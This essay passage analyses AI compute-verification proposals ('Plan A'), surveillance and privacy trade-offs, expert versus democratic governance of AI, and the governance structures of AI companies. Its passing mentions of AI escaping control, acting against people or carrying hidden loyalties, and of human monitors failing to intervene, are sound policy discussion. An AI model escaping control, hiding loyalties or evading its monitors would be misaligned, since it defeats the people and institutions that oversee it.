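To find out what the chips in a data centre are being used for, inspectors need devices on site. Some would be built into the chips, and others would be separate, such as taps on the cables that carry data between chips or sensors that record how much power the chips draw. In principle, a machine could analyse these readings confidentially, so that inspectors learned only whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions. But a tap could also reveal the questions, so how intrusive the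 inspection is depends on what information the device releases and who can change its settings later. Governments have yet to build such a system for AI. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare one.

### Plan A

The most detailed design for such a system is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, an American research group, presents in *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario published in July. Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the scenario's authors put the chance of Plan A happening at only 3 to 15 percent.

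The deal begins in 2029, when companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, must publicly declare them. Within a year, inspectors account for every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI compute, a share that by then equals about 2,800 H100-equivalents and costs about $18 million. In the meantime, nobody may train a new model, but existing models keep running. Each country installs devices in the other's data centres to check that no new training takes place.

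Hamamoto writes that by the end of the year each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, puts the figure slightly higher, with inspectors finding 98.5 percent of existing chips and missing 1.5 percent. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent of the total, even 1 percent is 2.8 million. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 2.8 million of them could repeat GPT-4's training run of 2 × 10^25 operations in about four hours, if someone could connect them in secret.

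The planners accept this risk because they calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn its hidden chips into a decisive advantage. The deal therefore does not need perfect enforcement, which would require inspectors to enter private homes. But a small hidden stock of chips becomes more dangerous as chips and algorithms improve, so the deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

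Once research resumed in 2030, chip factories and their customers would have to register with the government and submit to inspection, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would also have to register and prove they were secure against hackers. Those that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and show that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time, and cruder switches would be used until that software was ready. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that a country that broke the deal would probably lose its new data centres.

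Developers would also have to publish nearly all their research, though not their finished models. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the "beating heart" of the scheme, because other governments and independent researchers could see how a company trains its models and object. Publication should also make it harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model, and would let other companies catch up. After 2030 the two governments would stop companies from training new open-weight models, though nobody would search for existing ones. The planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

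The design is weakest on who makes the decisions. In one episode, published research reveals a worrying training method, and governments ban it if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", generally agree that it is unsafe. A critic on the web forum LessWrong objected that the plan describes in detail how governments would destroy each other's computers but says almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before that. One of the planners replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. As written, the plan leaves a few governments with huge discretionary power, and an American or Canadian voter could help remove only their own.

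Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticizes the scenario for treating the United States as a single machine under the president's control. Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, the states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman offers these limits on the president as reasons to doubt that the plan would work. They are also reassuring for anyone worried about democracy, as long as the president works through those institutions instead of bypassing them by declaring an emergency.

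### The comparison with controlled medicines

Many readers called Plan A a global panopticon, the word Bostrom used for his system of tags around everyone's necks. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers that the chip rules closely resemble the American rules for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspection, and pharmacies must also prove that they are secure. These rules annoy doctors and patients and occasionally contribute to crippling shortages, but they have not made America a dystopia, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14.

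Alexander expects the chip rules to be easier to enforce, since chip factories are fewer than drug factories and owned by larger companies. He thinks the rules would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and raise prices by perhaps a few percent. These figures are guesswork. The percentiles draw on his own estimate, a move from the 40th to the 75th, and that of a chip expert he consulted, who said from the 20th to the 95th.

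The comparison works well for factories and warehouses, but less well for pharmacies. When a pharmacy sells one of these medicines, it enters the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the rules do create a record about individual patients. The closest equivalent in AI would be a record of who asked a model for what.

Alexander also mentions cocaine, where enforcement led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. The same federal law covers Xanax, but police used such harsh methods for cocaine largely because it is easy to hide and ordinary people carry it. An AI chip that costs $40,000 and is useful only alongside thousands of others is much easier to control without searching anyone. The comparison therefore supports Alexander as long as dangerous AI depends on hardware that only companies own.

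Some of the controls already exist. Alexander lists five that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. One requires chipmakers to identify their customers, as banks do, and another requires an outside laboratory to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported. He remembers no outcry from the people who later denounced Plan A, which suggests some inconsistency on their part. The controls also show that governments can track chips without monitoring the general public, though not that more intrusive controls would be equally harmless.

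### Personal devices and a complete halt

The chip rules exclude laptops and phones because they are bad at training AI. The planners estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run across separate sites reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. If the world's consumer hardware seemed likely to double, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s, governments would either cap and tax sales or have manufacturers redesign their chips to prevent AI training.

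Alexander stresses that nobody would need a licence to own a laptop. Redesigning chips would be much less intrusive than inspecting homes, because officials would deal only with the manufacturer. But officials would still decide which calculations a person's own computer can perform, and old computers would go on working. The 5 to 10 percent figure also assumes something close to today's training methods. If better methods cut the necessary computation a hundredfold, 0.05 to 0.1 percent of the world's devices would be enough. With about 8 billion devices in use, that is 4 to 8 million, and criminals have taken over millions of computers at once.

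The planners know that this problem gets worse with time. In his introduction to the plan, Alexander writes that once people can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, governments can no longer verify a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. There are easy ways to slow this down, but he admits that stopping it entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of economic progress. This is one reason he wants to use the time the deal provides and then move on.

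A complete halt would have to last much longer. *AI 2040* includes a version called Plan S, in which governments verify that no large training runs are taking place and ban research into better algorithms. People could keep using existing models. According to Hamamoto, the planners think Plan S might be better than Plan A, but they expect such a deal to collapse within a decade or so. They also grant that its simplicity makes it harder for well-meaning but inexpert regulators to botch. Simplicity also has a political advantage, because an official who enforces a flat ban has less discretionary power than one who decides which models are safe enough.

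But a halt would reach many more people. One draft treaty for stopping the race to superintelligence would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents at any unmonitored site, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The smallest holding that Plan A's inspectors must account for in the first year is 175 times larger. Training one of the largest known models, at around 5 × 10^26 operations, would take 16 such chips nearly 2,000 years at half their maximum speed. The limit is so low because the ban has to work even if algorithms improve or people combine several small sites. A university laboratory or a small company could easily exceed it. The drafters concede that their treaty creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the world faces more without it.

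Some supporters of a halt want to restrict ideas as well. One of them argued, in reply to the planners, that a more efficient algorithm might make a superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, whatever governments did about data centres. He wanted legal penalties for sharing advanced AI research and access only for people with security clearances, and compared this to the secrecy around military radar. One of the planners answered that such limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Controlling AI conflicts most directly with liberal democracy when a government bans research and keeps the evidence secret, because voters then can't check whether the ban is justified.

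### What AI use would reveal

The critic on LessWrong worries less about monitoring who owns the chips than about monitoring what people do with them. In *AI 2040*, AI runs almost the whole economy, so a government that can read everything passing through the data centres can read a company's plans, an engineer's designs and a candidate's campaign strategy. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on everyone's computer, and asks whether oversight that universal has ever been justified.

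The plan does contain privacy rules. Providers would run some services with "zero data retention", which means that they store neither the user's questions nor the AI's answers. By the critic's account, however, the plan sets three ceilings for the whole world:

- 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services with guaranteed zero retention
- 100 million with "probabilistic" zero retention, a weaker protection
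- 100 billion with none

If the world reached all three ceilings, it would have 100,100,100,000 H100-equivalents. Guaranteed privacy would cover about one in a million of them. The weaker protection would cover about 0.1 percent, and the remaining 99.9 percent would have no protection of this kind. The scenario has only 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, but the guaranteed share would still be less than two in a million.

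These percentages probably make the plan look worse for ordinary conversation than it is, because talking to a chatbot takes little computing power. If one H100 can produce 1,000 tokens a second (a token is usually a word or part of one), 100,000 of them could produce 8.6 trillion tokens a day. That is about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, for each of 8.2 billion people. The 100 million chips with weaker protection could produce a thousand times as much, far more than anyone could read. More capable models would produce less text per chip, and AI agents process a lot of text that nobody reads. Still, most personal conversations might fit within the two protected categories.

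Most of the unprotected computing would presumably go to AI systems that do people's jobs, run businesses and control robots. The guarantee therefore answers the fear that officials would read everyone's private messages, but does little to address the critic's point about economic and political life. The protected services would also use weaker AI, so a newspaper or an opposition party that wanted the best models would have to give up the guarantee. Monitoring would also extend beyond data centres. In Alexander's introduction, governments confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all the parties to the deal watch closely.

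Alexander replies that people already live with this kind of surveillance. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company had decided against it. So strangers can already read a user's conversations and report them. Under Plan A, at least some services would keep no conversations for anyone to read, and Alexander is right that this would be an improvement for their users.

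It matters who holds the records, though. At present, an American official who wants someone's conversations generally has to ask the company for them and give a reason, and the company can refuse and go to court. Taps that gave the government direct access would bypass the company, the only other party that can object. People can also keep their conversations out of a company's records today by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but Plan A would stop companies from making new open-weight models. Few people do this now, but the option may matter a great deal to a journalist or a dissident.

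### The plan without its safeguards

Governments could adopt the controls in Plan A and leave out the protections. The critic points out that the plan includes an elaborate scheme to stop either superpower from training AI in secret, but nothing comparable to make either one respect its citizens' privacy. The United States has a strong reason to retaliate if China breaks the limit on training, but China has no obvious reason to object if the US government starts reading Americans' conversations with AI, and might prefer the freedom to do the same. Another participant in the discussion argued more generally that any plan that reduces the danger from AI while spreading power widely has a similar version that keeps the power with whoever carries it out, and that those people will prefer that version.

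Alexander shares part of this fear. He thinks a less idealistic government could pass the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish algorithms, which spreads it. The leading companies would find this easy to support, since the ban removes cheap competitors and the duty would reveal their secrets.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, similarly objected that the verification system could detect a country that broke the deal but would do little to prevent a government from abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that he underestimates how much power governments already have. A president can take control of an AI company's work under the Defense Production Act of 1950 or block a model with export controls, and officials can find out what happens inside a data centre if they want to. The paper argues that the taps would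 let the public and other countries see what the US government can already see.

Their answer is convincing about research. If every government and university can examine how a company trains its models, a president will find it harder to have one trained in secret to serve him. It is less convincing about the use of AI, because publishing an algorithm does not protect the people who type questions into the finished model. Using the Defense Production Act or blocking a model is also visible, and a company can challenge it in court. If a government quietly looked at data from a tap it had already installed, there might be nobody in a position to complain.

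One of the planners, replying to the critic on LessWrong, agreed that governments might begin with Plan A and slide into a more authoritarian version. But he said that this counts equally against every other plan, and asked whether the critic knew how to stop governments from being authoritarian. He expected an unregulated race to have fewer leading companies in fewer countries, and the public to know less about what those companies were doing. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of private use.

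That is a large concession, since it gives up the two features that critics disliked most. It would also add some danger. Another reader warned that without the ban, terrorists would engineer pandemics. A planner replied that they probably would eventually, but by then the world's defences might be good enough. If he is right, a government that insisted on the ban and very little privacy would need to explain why, because the system's designers do not think it depends on either.

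Competition between countries might also help protect privacy. One defender of the plan expected European governments to want AI that other countries could not spy on, and to audit each other's data centres to check. Private customers could then use the same companies. The critic doubted that Europe would give foreigners the security it arranged for its own officials, and preferred relying on start-ups to choosing between European, Chinese and American regulators. The defender agreed that losing open-weight models would harm privacy, but thought governments would probably restrict them anyway. The critic also thought this was likely, but did not consider it a reason to stop opposing the restrictions.

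### Disagreement about how capable AI will become

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam reviewed each of Plan A's restrictions and concluded that they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepted that the planners intend to prevent authoritarian rule, but called their proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and said that much of the twentieth century followed the same pattern of good intentions and oppressive methods. Naam favours third-party safety audits. He said he would reconsider if he saw evidence that AI could improve very quickly, escape control and act against people.

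Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports and answers Naam's case in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). He doesn't endorse the plan as written and agrees that its expansion of government power creates obvious dangers, but he thinks it is unreasonable to equate limits on computing with fascism and communism. He notes that free countries collect detailed records of everyone's income, fight a war on drugs and ordered people to stay at home during the Covid pandemic. He would like to abolish many such rules, but they did not turn the United States or Britain into authoritarian states. He also accuses Naam of comparing Plan A with a world in which nobody restricts AI and nothing goes badly wrong.

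Mowshowitz is right that Plan A is not authoritarian in itself, since elections, courts and newspapers would continue. Naam has a stronger case in his constitutional complaint, which is about the liberal part of liberal democracy, at least if inspectors can read what people ask AI systems. Mowshowitz's examples are also less reassuring than he suggests. The lockdowns ended within a couple of years, while Plan A would run for more than a decade, and the war on drugs is a poor argument for emergency measures that become permanent.

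Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the two sides differ mainly over how capable AI will become. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, Buterin observes that the planners expect superintelligence by 2040 in every scenario unless governments make an enormous effort to prevent it. Their opponents call the plan naive and a threat to freedom, but do not seem worried that superintelligence might concentrate power or leave humans powerless. Buterin argues that their lack of worry makes sense if AI will be a normal technology, but not if superintelligence is possible by 2030.

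Buterin does not know which of these worlds he lives in. He would join the plan's opponents if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the planners if he were sure that superintelligence was coming in 2030. He considers their proposal naive, but less naive than the alternatives. He therefore puts most of his effort into defences that would be useful in either world, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics, and suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown. Mowshowitz accepts the diagnosis, and says that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

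Buterin's diagnosis fits Naam, who doubts that AI can improve so quickly and says that evidence of it would change his mind. It is a poor fit for the critic on LessWrong, who accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that AI will run the whole economy and objects to the monitoring for that very reason. Krier likewise says that he is not disputing how capable AI will be. He thinks people's reactions depend more on whether they most fear AI systems, companies or governments. If AI becomes as powerful as the planners expect, the case for controlling it gets stronger, but so does the case against letting a government see everything people do with it. Better forecasts could therefore settle much of the argument with Naam, but not the question of how much of people's AI use inspectors should be able to read.

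## Whether AI should be governed by experts

Somebody has to decide how much of people's AI use inspectors may read, which models are too dangerous to release and when a halt should end. Few voters can follow the technical evidence behind such decisions, and most legislators can't either. According to Premise 3, experts will end up making these decisions, which would be a loss for democracy. Some philosophers have asked whether this loss might be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe.

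### Guardianship, technocracy and epistocracy

Guardianship is the view that those with superior knowledge should rule because ordinary citizens are not competent to govern. Plato gave the classic version in the *Republic*, where philosophers govern the city after decades of training. He compared them to a skilled navigator, who should steer the ship because the sailors know nothing of the stars. Technocracy is a narrower idea, in which rulers claim power because of their technical training, in fields such as engineering or economics, and not because of any special wisdom about how people should live.

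Epistocracy keeps elections but gives the better informed more political power. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people in 1861. Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) discusses several modern forms, including a council of well-informed citizens that could veto laws but not pass them. A version for governing AI might be a panel of scientists that could strike down any law it thought unsafe, without the legislature being able to override it.

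Under ordinary delegation, elected politicians can overrule the agency, as they can with a central bank. A licensing office staffed entirely by computer scientists is therefore compatible with democracy as long as the legislature can correct it. But delegation can turn into guardianship without any change in the law if legislators no longer understand the agency's work well enough to know when to step in.

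### The case for expert rule

The argument for giving experts the last word has four premises of its own:

- **Stakes:** modern technology can do irreversible harm on a vast scale, including to people not yet born.
- **Sacrifice:** preventing this harm requires people alive today to give up things they want.
- **Short-sightedness:** voters, and the politicians who need their votes, will not give up enough.
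- **Better rulers:** a small group that understood the danger could impose the sacrifices, and would.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979; English edition 1984) that democratic politics inevitably favours present interests, because "the nonexistent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless". An autocracy has the advantage that its leaders can order unpopular sacrifices without first winning consent. Jonas reluctantly weighed whether a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny might restrain technology better than a democracy could. He doubted that the communist governments of his day would restrain it, since they were as devoted to industrial growth as their rivals. He also wondered whether rulers might have to deceive the public by presenting restraint as a way to reach a hopeful future when the real motive was fear.

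The weak point in Jonas's case for tyranny is its reliance on the rulers being well informed. Jonas stressed that people's power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the consequences, which is why he wanted decision-makers to give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. His rulers would therefore need unusual caution more than unusual knowledge, and no examination can test for caution. If they were also free to deceive the public, nobody outside the government could tell whether they were being cautious or just trying to stay in power.

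The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defended the first three premises in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argued that because humans evolved in small groups with simple tools, they care most about those close to them, neglect the distant future and feel little more for a million victims than for a few. Technology also makes killing easier than rescuing. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu thought liberal democracies would probably have to accept closer surveillance to prevent terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. They also doubted that voters would choose leaders who asked them to consume much less for the sake of strangers.

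They did not recommend rule by experts, because authoritarian leaders have the same evolved psychology as everyone else and fewer people to correct them. Their remedy was moral enhancement, making people more altruistic and fair-minded through education and perhaps, one day, drugs or genetic changes. But somebody would have to decide which motives count as better. A government that could adjust its citizens' morals would have far more power over them than any AI regulator, so the remedy brings back the problem of guardianship in a worse form.

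### Dahl's answer

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), the American political scientist Robert Dahl examined guardianship, or rule by experts, in an area where democracy is very hard to defend. Nuclear strategy was complicated, a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people, and official secrecy hid much of the evidence. Dahl admitted that Americans had in practice already surrendered decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group of guardians, but denied that the group's knowledge entitled it to make them.

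Dahl argued that good rulers must understand what is good for the community, want to pursue it and know how to achieve it. Technical training helps only with the last of these, and only partly, because each specialist knows one field and nuclear policy involves many. A physicist can calculate what a warhead would do to a city, but the calculation doesn't settle whether a country should threaten cities to prevent a war, or how great a risk of annihilation it should run to defend an ally.

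Suppose every expert agrees that a new AI model would save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up medicine, and that it has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a billion deaths. The expected number of deaths is also 10,000 a year, so a person who cares only about averages would be indifferent. Without either of them making a technical mistake, another person might refuse to gamble with a billion lives for any benefit, and someone dying of cancer might want the model released.

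A defender of expert rule can reply that real disputes about AI are rarely about values alone. Experts disagree widely about how likely the danger is, and a voter who is sure that the likelihood is zero has probably got a fact wrong. Dahl's argument does not show that voters judge such facts well. It supports having an agency estimate the risk and elected politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. Even then, technical staff have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate and who must prove what when the evidence is thin, and these choices depend on values. Legislators therefore need to be able to question the agency's methods as well as read its conclusions.

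Someone also has to oversee the guardians. If citizens are too ignorant to choose policies, they may be too ignorant to choose the guardians, who will then have to choose one another. People do trust experts whose work they can't judge, such as doctors, but a patient can ask for a second opinion, refuse treatment or change doctors. Citizens under guardianship can do none of these things. The philosopher David Estlund also objects that even if would-be epistocrats are correct, that doesn't make them "boss".

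### Asking the public first

In *AGI and Democracy*, an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal (2023) apply a similar objection to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI roughly as AI that performs every human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They want the public to approve AGI before anyone builds it. They consider safety rules insufficient because rules about how to build AGI presuppose a decision to build it. A few people at a few companies are now making that decision, an arrangement Lazar and Pascal call self-evidently undemocratic.

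Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that consults the public still chooses the questions and decides which answers to use, and once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, their interests will tend to determine the agenda. If the public did approve AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want close democratic oversight and a well-funded public project alongside the private ones. They fear that even a safe and obedient AGI could end democracy. If it governed better than people, officials would let it first carry out their policies, then write the rules, and finally choose the priorities. Human supervisors would be a poor safeguard, since decades of research on automation suggest that people monitoring a machine often fail to intervene when they need to.

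Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can refuse a technology, but few people wanted cloned humans and no large industry depended on cloning. It is also unclear what would count as public approval of AGI, since voters in a general election choose between parties on dozens of issues, and a referendum in one country would not bind the others. A public that votes against AGI must also be able to stop companies from building it anyway, which requires permits and inspections much like those in Plan A. Democratic control over whether AGI exists is therefore a form of strict regulation rather than an alternative to it.

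Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had made a related complaint in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that a small and unrepresentative group dominated research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They thought this group's hopes for a vast, technologically transformed future influenced which dangers it studied and which remedies it would consider. They wanted a wider range of researchers and more public deliberation about risk. One of their examples was Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world, which they said argued for the need for ubiquitous surveillance that an authoritarian state might take over.

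Some readers replied that this was unfair to Bostrom, who hedges his conclusion and discusses the danger of abuse. A defender of the paper answered that Bostrom's audience mattered more than his intentions, because he had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top, and had put "turnkey totalitarianism" at the centre of public interviews. Another reader sensibly suggested that such work should either be clearly labelled as philosophy or meet the standard of caution expected of policy advice, including a study of how real surveillance states behaved. Bostrom's defenders were right about his text, but their correction does not answer the broader complaint that a few like-minded people were defining the risks for everyone else.

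### What experts and the public want

Polls can partly test the premise that the public is short-sighted, and so far Americans seem more cautious about AI than the companies building it. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, though, and most also rated economic growth as highly important. Support for restraint might shrink if it meant losing a useful assistant or waiting longer for a new drug.

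The people closest to the technology expect it to improve much faster than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares staff at Anthropic with the American public. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the study surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August. The table also includes figures from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the same study.

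| Belief | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study like a qualified professional | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will carry out research on its own by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% (workers only) | Over 50% |

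The two groups largely agree about the present but disagree about how fast AI will progress. Anthropic's staff work with the best models every day, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but they also work for a company whose value depends on those forecasts. If they are right, a regulator guided by public expectations could act too late, which is a good argument for putting people like them on advisory panels. But being right about the speed of progress would give them no special authority over how to respond to the danger, because someone who expects rapid progress can conclude either that it must slow down or that their own company must stay ahead.

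Experts also disagree among themselves. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on a survey of AI experts and an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults. According to WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*, 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Among the experts, 63 percent of men were optimistic, compared with 36 percent of women. This 27-point gap is more than two-thirds the size of the gap between experts and the public, so a panel's "expert view" could depend heavily on who sat on it, much as Cremer and Kemp feared.

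In a survey of almost 52,000 Americans that Anthropic (2026) published in June, 43 percent trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 percent who trusted the federal government and 15 percent who trusted AI companies. Yet 71 percent wanted the government involved. Many people apparently want experts to have a large role under public authority, which is closer to delegation than to guardianship.

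The same survey offers a rough test of epistocracy. About 6 percent of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They were about as likely as everyone else to support government involvement (74 percent compared with 71 percent), but much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Heavy users do not necessarily know more about AI, and this group was also younger, more male and more urban than the country as a whole. Giving extra votes to people like them would therefore favour their demographic groups as well as any knowledge of AI they had gained.

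People who agree that AI should be regulated disagree about who should do it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Government in some form therefore drew 61 percent, but no single part of it drew more than the industry. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI. Such distrust makes independent guardians attractive, even to people who don't consider themselves opponents of democracy.

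### Company leaders as unelected guardians

The leaders of AI companies already make many of the decisions a guardian would make, although no voter chose them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and proposed a plan for regulating it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but asked why anyone should trust the industry to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A company in the lead can sincerely fear the technology and still profit from rules that hold back its rivals.

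Anthropic has gone to unusual lengths to limit investors' influence. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October in preparation for selling shares to the public, describes the company's structure. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees may have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against those of people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

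Each founder gets one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can outvote all outside shareholders combined. If most of them can't agree, the share follows the way the public's votes split, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders together own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or about 10 percent of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's report that a fund with 846.8 million shares holds about 5 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave the founders with about 2 percent of the company in total and the same voting power.

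Under this arrangement, investors who want faster profits can't force the founders to release a model that the founders consider unsafe, and the pledge reduces the money the founders would gain from releasing it. But the arrangement protects the founders from the public as much as from investors. Outside shareholders would not make the company democratic either, because they vote in proportion to their wealth.

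The trust is the main check on them, and its strength is uncertain. Its four current members are the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and a physics professor at Harvard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would elect their own successors. Guardians would probably choose theirs the same way. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

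The founders' power can end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. The trust would then have the most power in the company. But the founders could stay for decades, and the most important decisions about superintelligence may come much sooner.

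OpenAI's leaders want companies to share some of these decisions. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, starting with people's ability to monitor the model. They suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to each of *N* successive tokens, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A score of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower score means better prediction.

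Shared limits would help with the problem Patel described, in which a company that is careful on its own falls behind. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards. But perplexity only measures where a model falls on a scale, and engineers have no special authority to decide where on that scale to set the limit. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this, since they call the size of the gap between AI and people a question "that society must answer". They don't name a legislature, court or regulator through which society could answer it.

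### Making company decisions accountable

Decision-makers are accountable when people outside their group can see the evidence, reverse the decision and remove those who made it. Publishing test results only helps outsiders see the evidence. An agreement among companies would give outsiders little power to reverse decisions or remove decision-makers, because the companies could change the limits together and voters could not dismiss any of them. The agreement could also be hard to distinguish from a cartel, since the leading producers would be agreeing on what nobody may sell.

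Anthropic's legal duty to humanity is weaker than it sounds. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make a public benefit corporation balance its duties, and $2 million of stock is enough if the company is listed. People who own no shares can't enforce the duty, even if the company was supposedly founded for their benefit. A statute could let a public authority enforce it for them.

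Amodei has asked for legislation, and he set out principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's proposal. They include risk assessments before training, independent evaluators inside companies and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Casar may be wrong about the policy, but Texans can vote him out, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its founders.

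A law would be much better than a private agreement even if companies supplied most of the technical advice. Congress could write the threshold into the statute, or let an agency set it and require the agency to explain each change. The evaluators should report to the agency, because a company that receives bad news first has a reason to soften it. The mandate could expire after a few years, so that legislators would have to look at the evidence again and vote.

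Elections are still a blunt way to ask people how much risk they will accept. Dahl suggested a more precise way in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). A "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, would study a single issue for up to a year with expert advisers. Such a group could hear from Anthropic's staff, their critics and independent scientists before recommending how capable AI should be allowed to become. If a company convened the group and could ignore its recommendation, the group would be only an input, in Lazar and Pascal's sense. It would carry more weight if Congress convened it and had to vote publicly on its recommendation.

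## How safety powers can be turned to other ends

Amodei wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. An official with that power can also block a model for some other reason and call it unsafe, or merely threaten to. This part of premise 3 doesn't depend on surveillance, because a licensing office can decide which AI companies prosper without reading anyone's private messages. Something similar happened in 2026, when the US government used national security laws against Anthropic. Two courts disagreed about whether the government had broken the law.

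### From a vague danger to a political weapon

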